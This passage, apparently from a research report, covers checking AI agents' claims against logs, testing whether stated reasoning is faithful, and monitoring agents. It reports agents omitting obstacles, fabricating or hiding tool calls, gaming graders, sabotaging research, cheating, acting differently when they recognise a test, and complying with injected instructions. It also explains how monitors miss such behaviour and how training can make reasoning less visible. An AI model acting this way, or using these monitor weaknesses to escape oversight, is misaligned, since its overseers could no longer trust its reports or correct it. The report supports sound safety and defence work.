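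An agent's exaggerations can also mislead the attackers using it. They may demand a ransom for data they never obtained but sincerely believe they have. An extortionist's confidence is poor evidence of theft if it rests on an agent's report, so a victim should still ask for a sample of the data.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

An agent can mislead its user without making a false claim. In an invented example, a manager asks an agent to total sales for January through March, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up January and February and reports, "I added up the sales files. The total is $84,000." Both sentences are true of the files it found, but the manager will probably take the figure as the total for all three months.

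In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which is apparently OpenAI's name for this failure.

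OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, which suggests that the models can often report obstacles when prompted. But a company that runs the same models in another harness would need to write and test its own instructions.

Unmentioned obstacles are harder to find than false claims. Transluce's researchers noted that a judge has to check the entire session to establish that the agent left something out. A reviewer who only looks for evidence of each claim will pass the sales report, because the log shows the agent opening two files and adding up the figures. The reviewer also has to find the failed commands, skipped steps and destructive actions in the log and check whether the agent mentioned them. Software can at least list these, because a failed attempt to open a file usually leaves an error message.

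### Matching claims to logged actions

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the type of claim. Of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified, 62.7% were about actions, such as "I pushed the changes". A reviewer can check these by finding the command in the log and confirming that it succeeded. Another 32.0% were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass". For these, a reviewer needs a logged check from after the last relevant edit, because an earlier check would not cover the final code. The remaining 5.3% were claims that the agent had not done something, such as "I did not modify the configuration". A reviewer has to search the log for any command that might have changed the file, including one that processed a whole folder without naming the file.

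Vispute and Kadam propose automating part of this work. In their system, the Agent Execution Record, an agent fills in a structured entry for each step, with the tool it used, the input it gave and its reasons. They also propose independent logging, which captures the same calls without relying on the agent. After the session, a program called a reconciler compares the two records and looks for four kinds of mismatch. The first case in the table below is the mistaken region search mentioned earlier, and the others are invented.

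| Agent's record | Independent log | Type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the Montreal region | A search of the Ashburn region | Wrong input |
| Looked up the error in the company manual | A web search for the same error | Wrong tool |
| Restarted the database | No such command | Fabricated call |
| No entry | Deletion of a log file | Hidden call |

The reconciler then gives the session a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score is based on how completely the records cover each other, how often the tools match, and the rates of fabricated and hidden calls. The agent cannot set its own score, because a separate program writes it.

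A high score could still hide a serious problem. If an agent made 200 calls and left out only the one that deleted a log file, its record would cover 99.5% of the calls. A security team should therefore read the list of mismatches, starting with hidden calls that changed or deleted something, and use the score mainly to compare large numbers of sessions.

In the proposed logging, the proxy records the tool servers' responses, but the shell trap logs nothing after a command starts. A company could use the trap's log to confirm that an agent started the tests, but not that they passed. To check whether they passed, the company would also have to save the command's output and exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded.

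The reconciler also works from the structured entries and does not read the agent's closing message. An agent could record every call correctly and still falsely tell the user that all tests pass. To catch that, another step would have to split the message into claims and match each one to an entry, which is the task that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model did badly.

Other tools aim to make that link directly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite LEDGER, which connects claims to evidence in a graph that an auditor can follow, and HANSEL, which extracts evidence from the sessions of web-browsing agents. TRACER records which tool result supports each claim as the agent writes it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest that the software displaying a report should mark any outcome claim that has no corresponding check in the log. This would have flagged "all tests pass" in the session where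 the agent had only searched the test files.

### Explanations generated from the log

A company can also have other software write a new account from the log instead of checking the agent's own. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in stages. The system first divides the user's request into separate requirements. At each step of the session, a language model judges whether the agent is acting as if it has met a requirement, and cites the log entries that support its judgement. Ordinary code rejects citations to entries that do not exist or are of the wrong kind, then labels each requirement. Finally, a language model turns the labelled record into prose, with instructions to add nothing new.

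The labels depend on the agent's behaviour and on two kinds of evidence. External evidence comes from the environment, such as the output of a tool, and internal evidence comes from the agent, such as its notes or the inputs it gave to a tool. If the agent acts as if it has met a requirement but has neither kind of evidence for this, the system labels the requirement "ungrounded". Other labels cover the opposite mistake, in which the agent has evidence that it has met a requirement but carries on as if it had not.

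For a security team, the most doubtful label is "self grounded", which means the only evidence is internal. The system treats this as agreement between behaviour and evidence. Suppose the agent in the invoice example had run only the invoice test but had written in its notes that all the other tests pass too. Those notes could count as internal evidence for its claim that all tests pass. A team using this system to check claims should accept only external evidence.

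The researchers tested the system on 548 sessions in which agents answered questions using tools such as web search. For 32 of the sessions, a person created a reference record from the log. On average, the system's records matched 81.6% of the entries in the reference records. When the researchers asked the same language model to fill in the whole record in one attempt, its records matched only 6.1%.

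This comparison probably exaggerates the system's advantage. The record is complicated and any wrong detail made an entry count as an error, so the low score may partly reflect how hard the format is to complete in one attempt. The measure also doesn't explicitly penalize extra entries that the system invented.

Comparing the finished explanations is fairer. Human reviewers judged none of the system's 32 explanations unfaithful to the log, but they rejected 46% of those the model wrote directly from the log without the intermediate record. Asking a chatbot to summarise a long session log therefore seems risky, at least with the small Gemini model in this test.

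The results also depend on the quality of the log. The system's records matched 90.4% and 84.2% of the reference entries for the two agents that the researchers built, but 64.4% for an outside collection whose logs mostly lacked explicit tool calls. A defender working from another organisation's logs may face the same problem. Vineis and colleagues also stress that their system does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

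Their study is further evidence that model judges are too generous. When people rated the overall quality of 23 explanations that the model had written directly from logs, they rated 22% favourably, while a model judge rated 83% favourably.

### Which tools have been tested

These approaches are at different stages, and none of the tests involved reports from attackers' agents.

| Approach | Status | Evidence |
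|---|---|---|
| Model judging single claims against a log (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich) | Tested, with poor results | Kappa of 0.185 on 99 claims that people also judged |
| Model judging whole sessions for overselling (Transluce) | In use for research | Applied to 8,600 sessions, with spot checks and a small hand-labelled set |
| Explanations generated from logs (Vineis and colleagues) | Tested on question answering | 548 sessions, 32 of them with a human reference |
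| Reconciler with independent logs (Vispute and Kadam) | Proposed | Preliminary deployment on an agent that diagnoses outages, with wider validation still under way |
| Marking outcome claims that have no logged check (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich) | Proposed | None yet |

For now, the simplest checks are the safest to automate. If the log is complete, a program can reliably report that it contains no push command or that a test command returned an error. A person, or a model tested on similar claims, still has to judge whether there is enough support for a vague claim such as "the login system is now secure".

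Better displays may not be enough to help that person. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants found basic action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. A company that buys such a tool should therefore plant false claims in test reports and count how many its reviewers catch.

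## Judging whether the stated reasons drove the decision

An agent's report can match the log in every detail and still give the wrong reason for what the agent did. In the Hugging Face case, for example, nobody could test whether the agents' stated interest in the scorer drove the attack.

A log can't show whether an agent's stated reason drove its decision, because it records only one run. If an agent writes that a file persuaded it to act, checking that claim requires finding out what the agent would have done without the file.

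*From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on ten combinations of model and harness, using simulated tasks with fictional records and policies. When the researchers withheld the evidence that should have decided whether to act, agents sometimes acted anyway. A conflicting claim from the requester affected them more than missing evidence did. The paper says its analysis captures "observable support rather than internal reliance", meaning that a reader can tell from a log that an agent had good evidence for an action, but not that the evidence led to the action.

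### Three kinds of test

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. They pick out the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and count how often its text mentions the hint. If a model switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those, it discloses the hint in 25% of the switches. Some switches may be chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers also need repeated runs without the hint.

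In a second test, researchers edit the reasoning text by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then have the model continue to an answer. If the answer follows from the mistake, the text was influencing the model. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the edited passage, or it may have corrected the mistake without saying so in the text.

In the third test, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They find a pattern that goes with a decision, then strengthen or weaken the pattern to see whether the decision changes. Li and colleagues used this approach when they suppressed the signal associated with spotting a vulnerability.

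| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hint | An influence that the text leaves out | Any influence the tester did not plant | The ability to rerun the model |
| Edit the reasoning | Text that has no effect on the answer | Influences that never appear in the text | The ability to replace the raw reasoning |
| Change the activations | A decision or motive missing from the text | Anything the chosen pattern does not capture | The model's internals |

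A defender who recovers an attacker's session log can't run any of these tests on the original agent. A company can run the first test on its own agents by removing the cited reason and repeating the task, as in the invoice example. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually can't run the other two.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the hint test in 2023 and found that features of a prompt could bias a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues shortened and paraphrased reasoning text and added mistakes to it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) credits their work with establishing that the choice of test affects the conclusion about faithfulness. Anthropic's 2025 study gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), the models mentioned the hints they used in fewer than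 20% of cases, but this single figure doesn't show how the rate varied between hints.

Later work also makes it hard to treat such a figure as a fixed property of a model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. It also cites a study that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings, where nobody had planted a hint. That study treated unfaithfulness in these settings as a broader question than whether models disclose hints.

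### Reasoning written before an action

Wang tested agents playing poker, where software can check each decision against a rule. Before each move in the main diagnostic, the agent wrote four labelled lines giving its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify paying to stay in, the rule it was applying, and its decision.

The agents nearly always did what they said they would do. When they labelled their decision, their move contradicted the label 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang used a simple program to infer the decision from phrases in ordinary prose, the rate appeared to be 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often mistook an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected for its decision. An analyst who searches narration for phrases such as "I should delete" could make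 the same mistake.

The reasoning matched the decision less reliably. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the minimum it needed at 16.7%. It restated a rule to raise whenever the gap exceeded five percentage points, then decided only to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". In one run, 13.9% of Haiku's decisions broke the rule it had just written. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut this to 6.8%.

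Difficulty with arithmetic probably does not explain these departures, since it should produce errors in both directions, and 99.5% of Haiku's 218 departures in an earlier run were on the cautious side. The stated rule therefore explained those decisions poorly, and the remark about marginal strength may have been closer to the real reason. Departures from the stated rule also varied by model, making up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

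A company could require its own agents to state their inputs, rule and decision separately before a risky action, and have software check these for contradictions. This needs no access to the model's internals, though it would miss an agent whose stated reasons are consistent but false.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decide before they reason. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two sets of requests where the model had to choose whether to call a tool. They used a simple classifier to predict that choice from the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning. The classifier scored above 90% for both models on both sets, where guessing would score 50%. The early prediction also agreed with one made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

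Prediction alone does not prove that the model had already decided. Some requests obviously need a tool and others come with no tools at all, so the classifier may partly have been reading the request. The researchers therefore tried to change the decision. They averaged the activations that came before tool calls, subtracted the average for other responses, and called the difference **v**. They then altered the model's activations **h** as follows:

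**h′** = **h** + α**v**

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away from calling one. The table gives the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

| Model and set of requests | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
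| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Pushing the activations in an unrelated direction changed no choices, so the effect was specific to tool calls.

The reasoning text often justified the imposed choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally replied that it could not play the song. With altered activations, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two model judges sorted the changed responses by type and agreed on 161 induced tool calls. In 108 of these, the reasoning mainly invented facts or wishes to support the call, and in another 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it.

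Preventing a tool call left more visible signs in the reasoning. In 61 of the 88 cases where the judges agreed, the reasoning contained much more hedging than before or changed direction partway through. An attentive reader might have noticed a problem without being able to identify it.

The experiment shows that a model can write a plausible justification for a choice someone else forced on it, but not that reasoning normally has no effect. The researchers altered the activations throughout the response, including while the model was reasoning, so the change may have worked partly through the reasoning text. Qwen's choices also changed more often with reasoning switched on. On When2Call, the researchers induced tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without.

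### Turning internal states into text

A classifier can detect only the pattern its designers trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed by Anthropic. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. This training doesn't require the description to be true, so the researchers check important findings by other means.

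One of their experiments combines this method with a hint test. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one, but when the standing instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number. The reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations but never in what the model wrote.

The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edited versions to alter the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random alteration. This is good evidence that the unmentioned reward influenced the answer. However, the setting was artificial, and the researchers note that small changes to the prompt affected the behaviour.

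The method has also found signs that models recognise tests without saying so in their reasoning. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A defender who read only the reasoning would have had an incomplete account of why the model behaved well. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, reports that the method registered test awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

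Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, contain similar findings. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these were transgressive. The model also did not always state its awareness of tests or its reasoning about grading. Its reasoning text was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, which makes it harder to compare the text with the model's internals.

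For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used internal readings to score how strongly awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the connection reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The model may have mentioned the test in some of those transcripts, so the 43% doesn't measure how often it hid a reason. cheema also points out that the system card has little information about how awareness of a test changed the model's behaviour.

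A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one added line that the environment was a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The experiment used a single artificial environment, and the post calls its results very tentative. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its faithfulness in a laboratory may be a poor guide to its faithfulness during an attack.

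### Descriptions that missed unsafe actions

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows that investigators can go badly wrong by quoting descriptions of a model's activations as evidence, even though these descriptions read like a record of its thoughts. The study tested an open model with about 7 billion parameters in simulated office tasks where an attacker had planted instructions in the material the model read. In the main set of 280 cases, the model took an unsafe action in 141 and resisted the planted instructions in 99. The other 40 cases contained no attack.

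In two of the unsafe cases, a user asked for the time of their next yoga class. The calendar contained planted instructions to send an email in one case and delete a file in the other, and the model tried to comply. The generated descriptions mentioned things that were in neither the task nor the attack, such as trades and harvesting errors. A program that searched the descriptions for words associated with security risks labelled both cases benign. Across the whole set, it caught only 49 of the 141 unsafe actions.

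Sinha also trained a classifier on the descriptions. It flagged 136 of the 141 unsafe cases before the action, but it also flagged 94 of the 99 cases where the model resisted. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise that an attack was present, so its flags were little help in predicting whether the model would obey.

To isolate that second question, Sinha retrained the monitors on only the cases that contained an attack. The table shows how well each method ranked unsafe cases above cases where the model resisted. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

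| Source of the prediction | Score before the action |
|---|---|
| The model's activations | 85.3% |
| The text the model had read | 85.5% |
| The model's own forecast of whether it would comply | 61.5% |
| Generated descriptions of the activations | 57.0% |

The activations contained useful information about the coming action, but the descriptions left out most of it. Generating three descriptions for each activation instead of one raised their score to 70.4%. The model's own forecast was also weak, so a defender would have learned little by asking this agent what it was about to do. An ordinary program that read the same material as the model performed as well as the best program that read the model's activations, at least on attacks similar to those in its training data.

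These results come from small models on one benchmark, and only one of them had a tool for generating descriptions. Anthropic's larger models may produce better descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details in theirs. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that appeared at several neighbouring points in the text. An investigator could use a recurring theme to decide what to test next, but should not cite a single description as proof of motive.

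### Comments and later explanations

Reasoning text that comes before an action can at least influence it. Code comments are harder to classify because a model writes them as part of the action. A comment may help determine the line of code below it, but a message at the end of the script can't affect the code above it.

There is much less evidence on comments than on reasoning text. Pan and colleagues came close to an editing test when they put a wrong step into a block of comments, but the comments came from a different model and were about how to solve a programming problem. They did not test whether comments such as JADEPUFFER's remark about "High-ROI" databases give an agent's real reason for choosing a target.

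Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, which are stored shortcuts for longer sequences of code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The line set a variable, but it made a claim about the code, as a comment would. Nothing the model wrote showed an intent to mislead whatever would grade its work, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it meant the line to do so.

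Anyone who read the whole script could have found the macro and seen that the claim was false. The motive was visible only in the internal evidence, which could be invented, as Sinha found. An attacker's agent also might not write such lines, since a throwaway payload may never be graded.

An explanation written after an action can't have influenced that action, so it could easily be a reconstruction. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would naturally assume the answer came from the tool.

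Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of how signals moved through the model supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The log would show that the tool returned a different number, while the internal evidence helped explain why the model ignored it.

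An agent's later explanations may also misdescribe its method. In the same tests of Fable 5.2, peralice found that the model had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid what its solutions were doing. The explanations were convincing enough that peralice first suspected a fault in the grading software.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's reasoning text is a better guide than what it tells its user. *Lie to Me* cites a study suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes a test in which Mythos Preview took over a session that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. A later version of the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its outputs were much more likely than other models' to depart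 from its own reasoning, a mismatch that a reader who saw only the outputs would have missed.

### From single decisions to long runs

None of these experiments followed an agent through hundreds of connected decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied single tool choices, and Sinha's cases had three steps. The poker agents made thousands of decisions, but each hand started afresh. *From Evidence to Action* proposes, as a next step, varying the evidence at each stage of a longer task. The results therefore show ways narration can be unfaithful, but investigators can't use them to estimate how often it is unfaithful in a long session log.

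Small rates can also add up. In poker, Haiku's actions contradicted its stated decisions 0.7% of the time. At that rate, an agent making 100 independent decisions has about a 50% chance of at least one contradiction. An investigator who needs to explain one destructive command should check the reasoning around that command rather than rely on the agent's average rate.

Long runs also make it harder to define the real reason for a decision, because an agent rereads its earlier text, and an explanation that had no influence at first can affect later decisions. Suppose an agent chooses a server for no stated reason, then writes that it did so because the server holds backups. At the next step it reads that sentence and starts looking for backups. The explanation may be wrong about why the agent chose the server but still be the reason it looked for backups.

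A company could test this by saving the state of the environment before an important action, removing the sentence about backups and restarting the agent from that point. It would need several runs with the sentence and several without, since the agent might act differently by chance. This is feasible in a simulation, but after a real attack the defender usually lacks the agent's instructions and can't restore every outside system to its earlier state.

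### Two views of unfaithful reasoning

One view is that known cases of unfaithfulness make narration unsafe to rely on. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that a strong model can solve a problem internally and then write a plausible explanation. The essay also says that training makes this more likely because it rewards models for giving reasons that human evaluators find acceptable.

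The evidence supports this view when the question is whether an agent had a further motive. Opus 4.6 left the reward for even numbers out of its text, so the absence of a suspicious reason proves little. But researchers built many of the examples to produce unfaithfulness, or selected them because something had gone wrong, so they don't establish that most stated reasons are false. Wang's experience with the phrase-matching program also shows that some apparent unfaithfulness is only measurement error.

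The opposing view is that a model can't easily falsify reasoning it needs for a hard task. If it must write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, removing or disguising them should make it fail. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reasoning in human language therefore gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but warned that this chance might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* supported the optimistic view by showing that models had difficulty controlling what their reasoning contained.

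More recent results weaken the argument. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make models monitorable are deteriorating. One is models' need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

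OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improving pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, also improves this unwritten reasoning. It also found that later training can give models more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The longest tasks still offer some protection, since AISI found that models had trouble leaving out specified content when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

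Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a difficult step, it may not need to write down its motive. For example, an agent attacking a database may have to write out how an encryption function behaves in order to use it correctly, but it can do this without writing why it chose that database. Reasoning text is therefore likely to be more reliable about how an agent carried out a difficult step than about why it took that step.

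A stated reason against an action can be useful even when it had no influence on the decision. *Mind the GAP* proposes flagging agents whose reasoning names a risk shortly before they make a forbidden tool call. Such reasoning clearly did not determine the action, since the agent went ahead. Flagging works only when the reasoning is visible and contains phrases the software recognises.

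## Monitoring one's own agents through their reasoning

An organisation that runs its own agents can watch them while they work. A monitor needs only enough evidence to catch a harmful session, so the organisation doesn't have to settle whether the agents' stated reasons are faithful. It can also plant bad behaviour to find out how much its monitor misses, which a defender can't do with an attacker's agent.

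### How a monitor works

According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring detects mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Detecting one can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so another language model usually reads it first. AISI says that one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text, alongside conventional security and network monitoring.

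In an invented example, a company asks an agent to speed up a slow set of tests. The harness sends the session to a monitor, along with the user's request and an instruction to estimate the probability that the agent did something the user would not want. The agent's commands delete two tests but don't show whether those tests were duplicates, so the monitor gives a score of 0.3 when it sees only the commands. When it also sees the reasoning text, which includes "I can't make these two faster, so I'll remove them and not mention it," it gives a score of 0.95. The company's threshold is 0.8, so only the second score creates an alert for a person to review.

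The company also has to decide when the monitor reads the session. If it reads afterward, it can see everything the agent did, but by then the tests are gone. If it checks each risky action in advance, it can prevent the deletion, but it slows the agent and sees only the session so far. As of March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked actions after the agents had taken them. SecurityBrief reported that shorter delays could eventually let OpenAI check actions beforehand.

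After agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people outside the test, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

A monitor with a lower threshold catches more bad sessions but also flags more innocent ones. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent sessions that the monitor flags. Researchers often compare catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

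METR used this approach in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Its researchers gave agents a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an election, and in some runs a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. They told the monitor only about the main task. For each pairing of agent and monitor, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs with no side task.

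A false-alarm rate of 5% is workable in an experiment but not in a large company. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day and nearly all of them are harmless. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 100 false alerts a day. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, that is 25 hours of work, or about a full day for three people.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Review time at 15 minutes each | Reviewers working 8 hours |
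|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,250 hours | 156 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 250 hours | 31 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 25 hours | 3 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 2.5 hours | Less than 1 |

Raising the threshold can't increase the catch rate and usually lowers it, so the company shouldn't expect to match METR's catch rates at 0.1%. A strict threshold is also harder to set, because only one in 1,000 innocent sessions should exceed it, and a single odd session could change it a lot. The company would need tens of thousands of sessions that it had good reason to think were innocent.

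Checking every action makes the problem worse. If each session had 59 actions, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, and a monitor had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 5.7% of sessions would contain a false alert. That would interrupt roughly 5,700 sessions a day. A company that wants to check actions in advance should therefore check only the few kinds that could cause serious harm.

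Some research instead reports a single score, such as g-mean², which OpenAI has used. It multiplies the share of bad runs the monitor catches by the share of innocent runs it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs with a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81, while one that catches 70% with a 0.1% false-alarm rate scores 0.70. At 100,000 sessions a day, though, the higher-scoring monitor would raise 10,000 false alerts, compared with 100 for the other. Buyers should ask for the two rates separately.

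### What reading the reasoning adds

In 2025, the case for reading agents' reasoning looked strong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods. It also recommended that developers consider how their decisions might affect their ability to monitor it.

That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported on 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some changed an agent's surroundings and tested whether a monitor could tell why the agent's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether a monitor could identify the steps an agent took to solve a problem, or predict a measurable result such as cheating on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions and final outputs alone. Longer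 reasoning was generally easier to monitor. An exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

METR's experiment, published in January 2026, gives a clearer idea of how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps monitors. When the agent was GPT-5, monitors that saw only its actions and outputs caught an average of 52% of the runs in which it completed the side task. Monitors that also saw its reasoning text caught 80%.

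The gain was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's researchers had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out useful evidence. Monitors also caught this model very often without seeing its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

The 80% figure is probably optimistic for an agent that is trying hard to avoid detection, because the researchers did not prompt the agents to conceal their reasoning. They also used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. The strongest monitors tended to fail when an agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning, with few visible actions. Reading the reasoning should help most in those cases.

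Monitors also fairly often noticed the unrelated activity but judged it not suspicious enough to flag. A company could reduce this problem by telling the monitor exactly what the agent may do, which leaves less room to justify anything else.

Monitors caught agents more often when the monitors were more capable, and less often when the agents were. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When monitors couldn't read the reasoning, agents went uncaught more often the further their time horizon exceeded the monitor's. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the same monitor should therefore expect to catch them less often.

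### What developers report about their own agents

The most detailed public figures on monitoring in daily use come from OpenAI. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None of the conversations outside these tests reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. A safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed the moderate alerts.

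The 1,000 alerts amount to about seven a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. A small team could review that many carefully. But this rate includes all moderate alerts, true and false, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported through other channels, as well as some they had not reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of all bad sessions the monitor caught. Employees report behaviour they can see, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to find. To estimate the catch rate, OpenAI would need to plant subtler cases or have people search a random sample of the sessions the monitor had not flagged.

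An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI tool raised an alert about the agents' message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists monitoring of internal agents as one layer of protection, along with sandboxing, alignment tests and safeguards that block actions. Some of these layers can still work when a reviewer makes the wrong decision.

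Outsiders rarely get to assess this kind of monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers also publish their own assessments, such as Anthropic's August risk report, which covers catastrophic risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

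One known problem at Anthropic was incomplete monitoring. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Even a good monitor can't catch anything in a session it never receives. If a company monitors 90% of its sessions and catches 80% of the bad ones among them, it catches 72% of bad sessions overall, or fewer if the bad sessions are concentrated among the unmonitored ones.

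### How training affects reasoning text

Developers can make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring while trying to improve the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward during training whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat. This encourages the model to stop cheating, but also to cheat without writing about it. Afterwards, a monitor that reads the reasoning may find fewer plans to cheat even if the model cheats as often as before.

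In 2025 OpenAI described its reasoning models' chains of thought as a private space where training does not punish a model for what it thinks. But training can still affect the text indirectly, since a model may learn to avoid reasoning that tends to end in low-scoring answers. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the full paper on OpenAI's evaluations, also discusses length penalties, which can compress the reasoning. Anthropic's August risk report covers a related problem, the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure, which thezvi's summary says happened "quite a lot".

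The evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, has changed over the past year. In December 2025, OpenAI found that monitorability did not meaningfully decline over two large training runs. In March 2026, it found that models became less able to control what they write in their reasoning with further training and longer thinking, though larger models were somewhat more able to do so. In November, however, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control.

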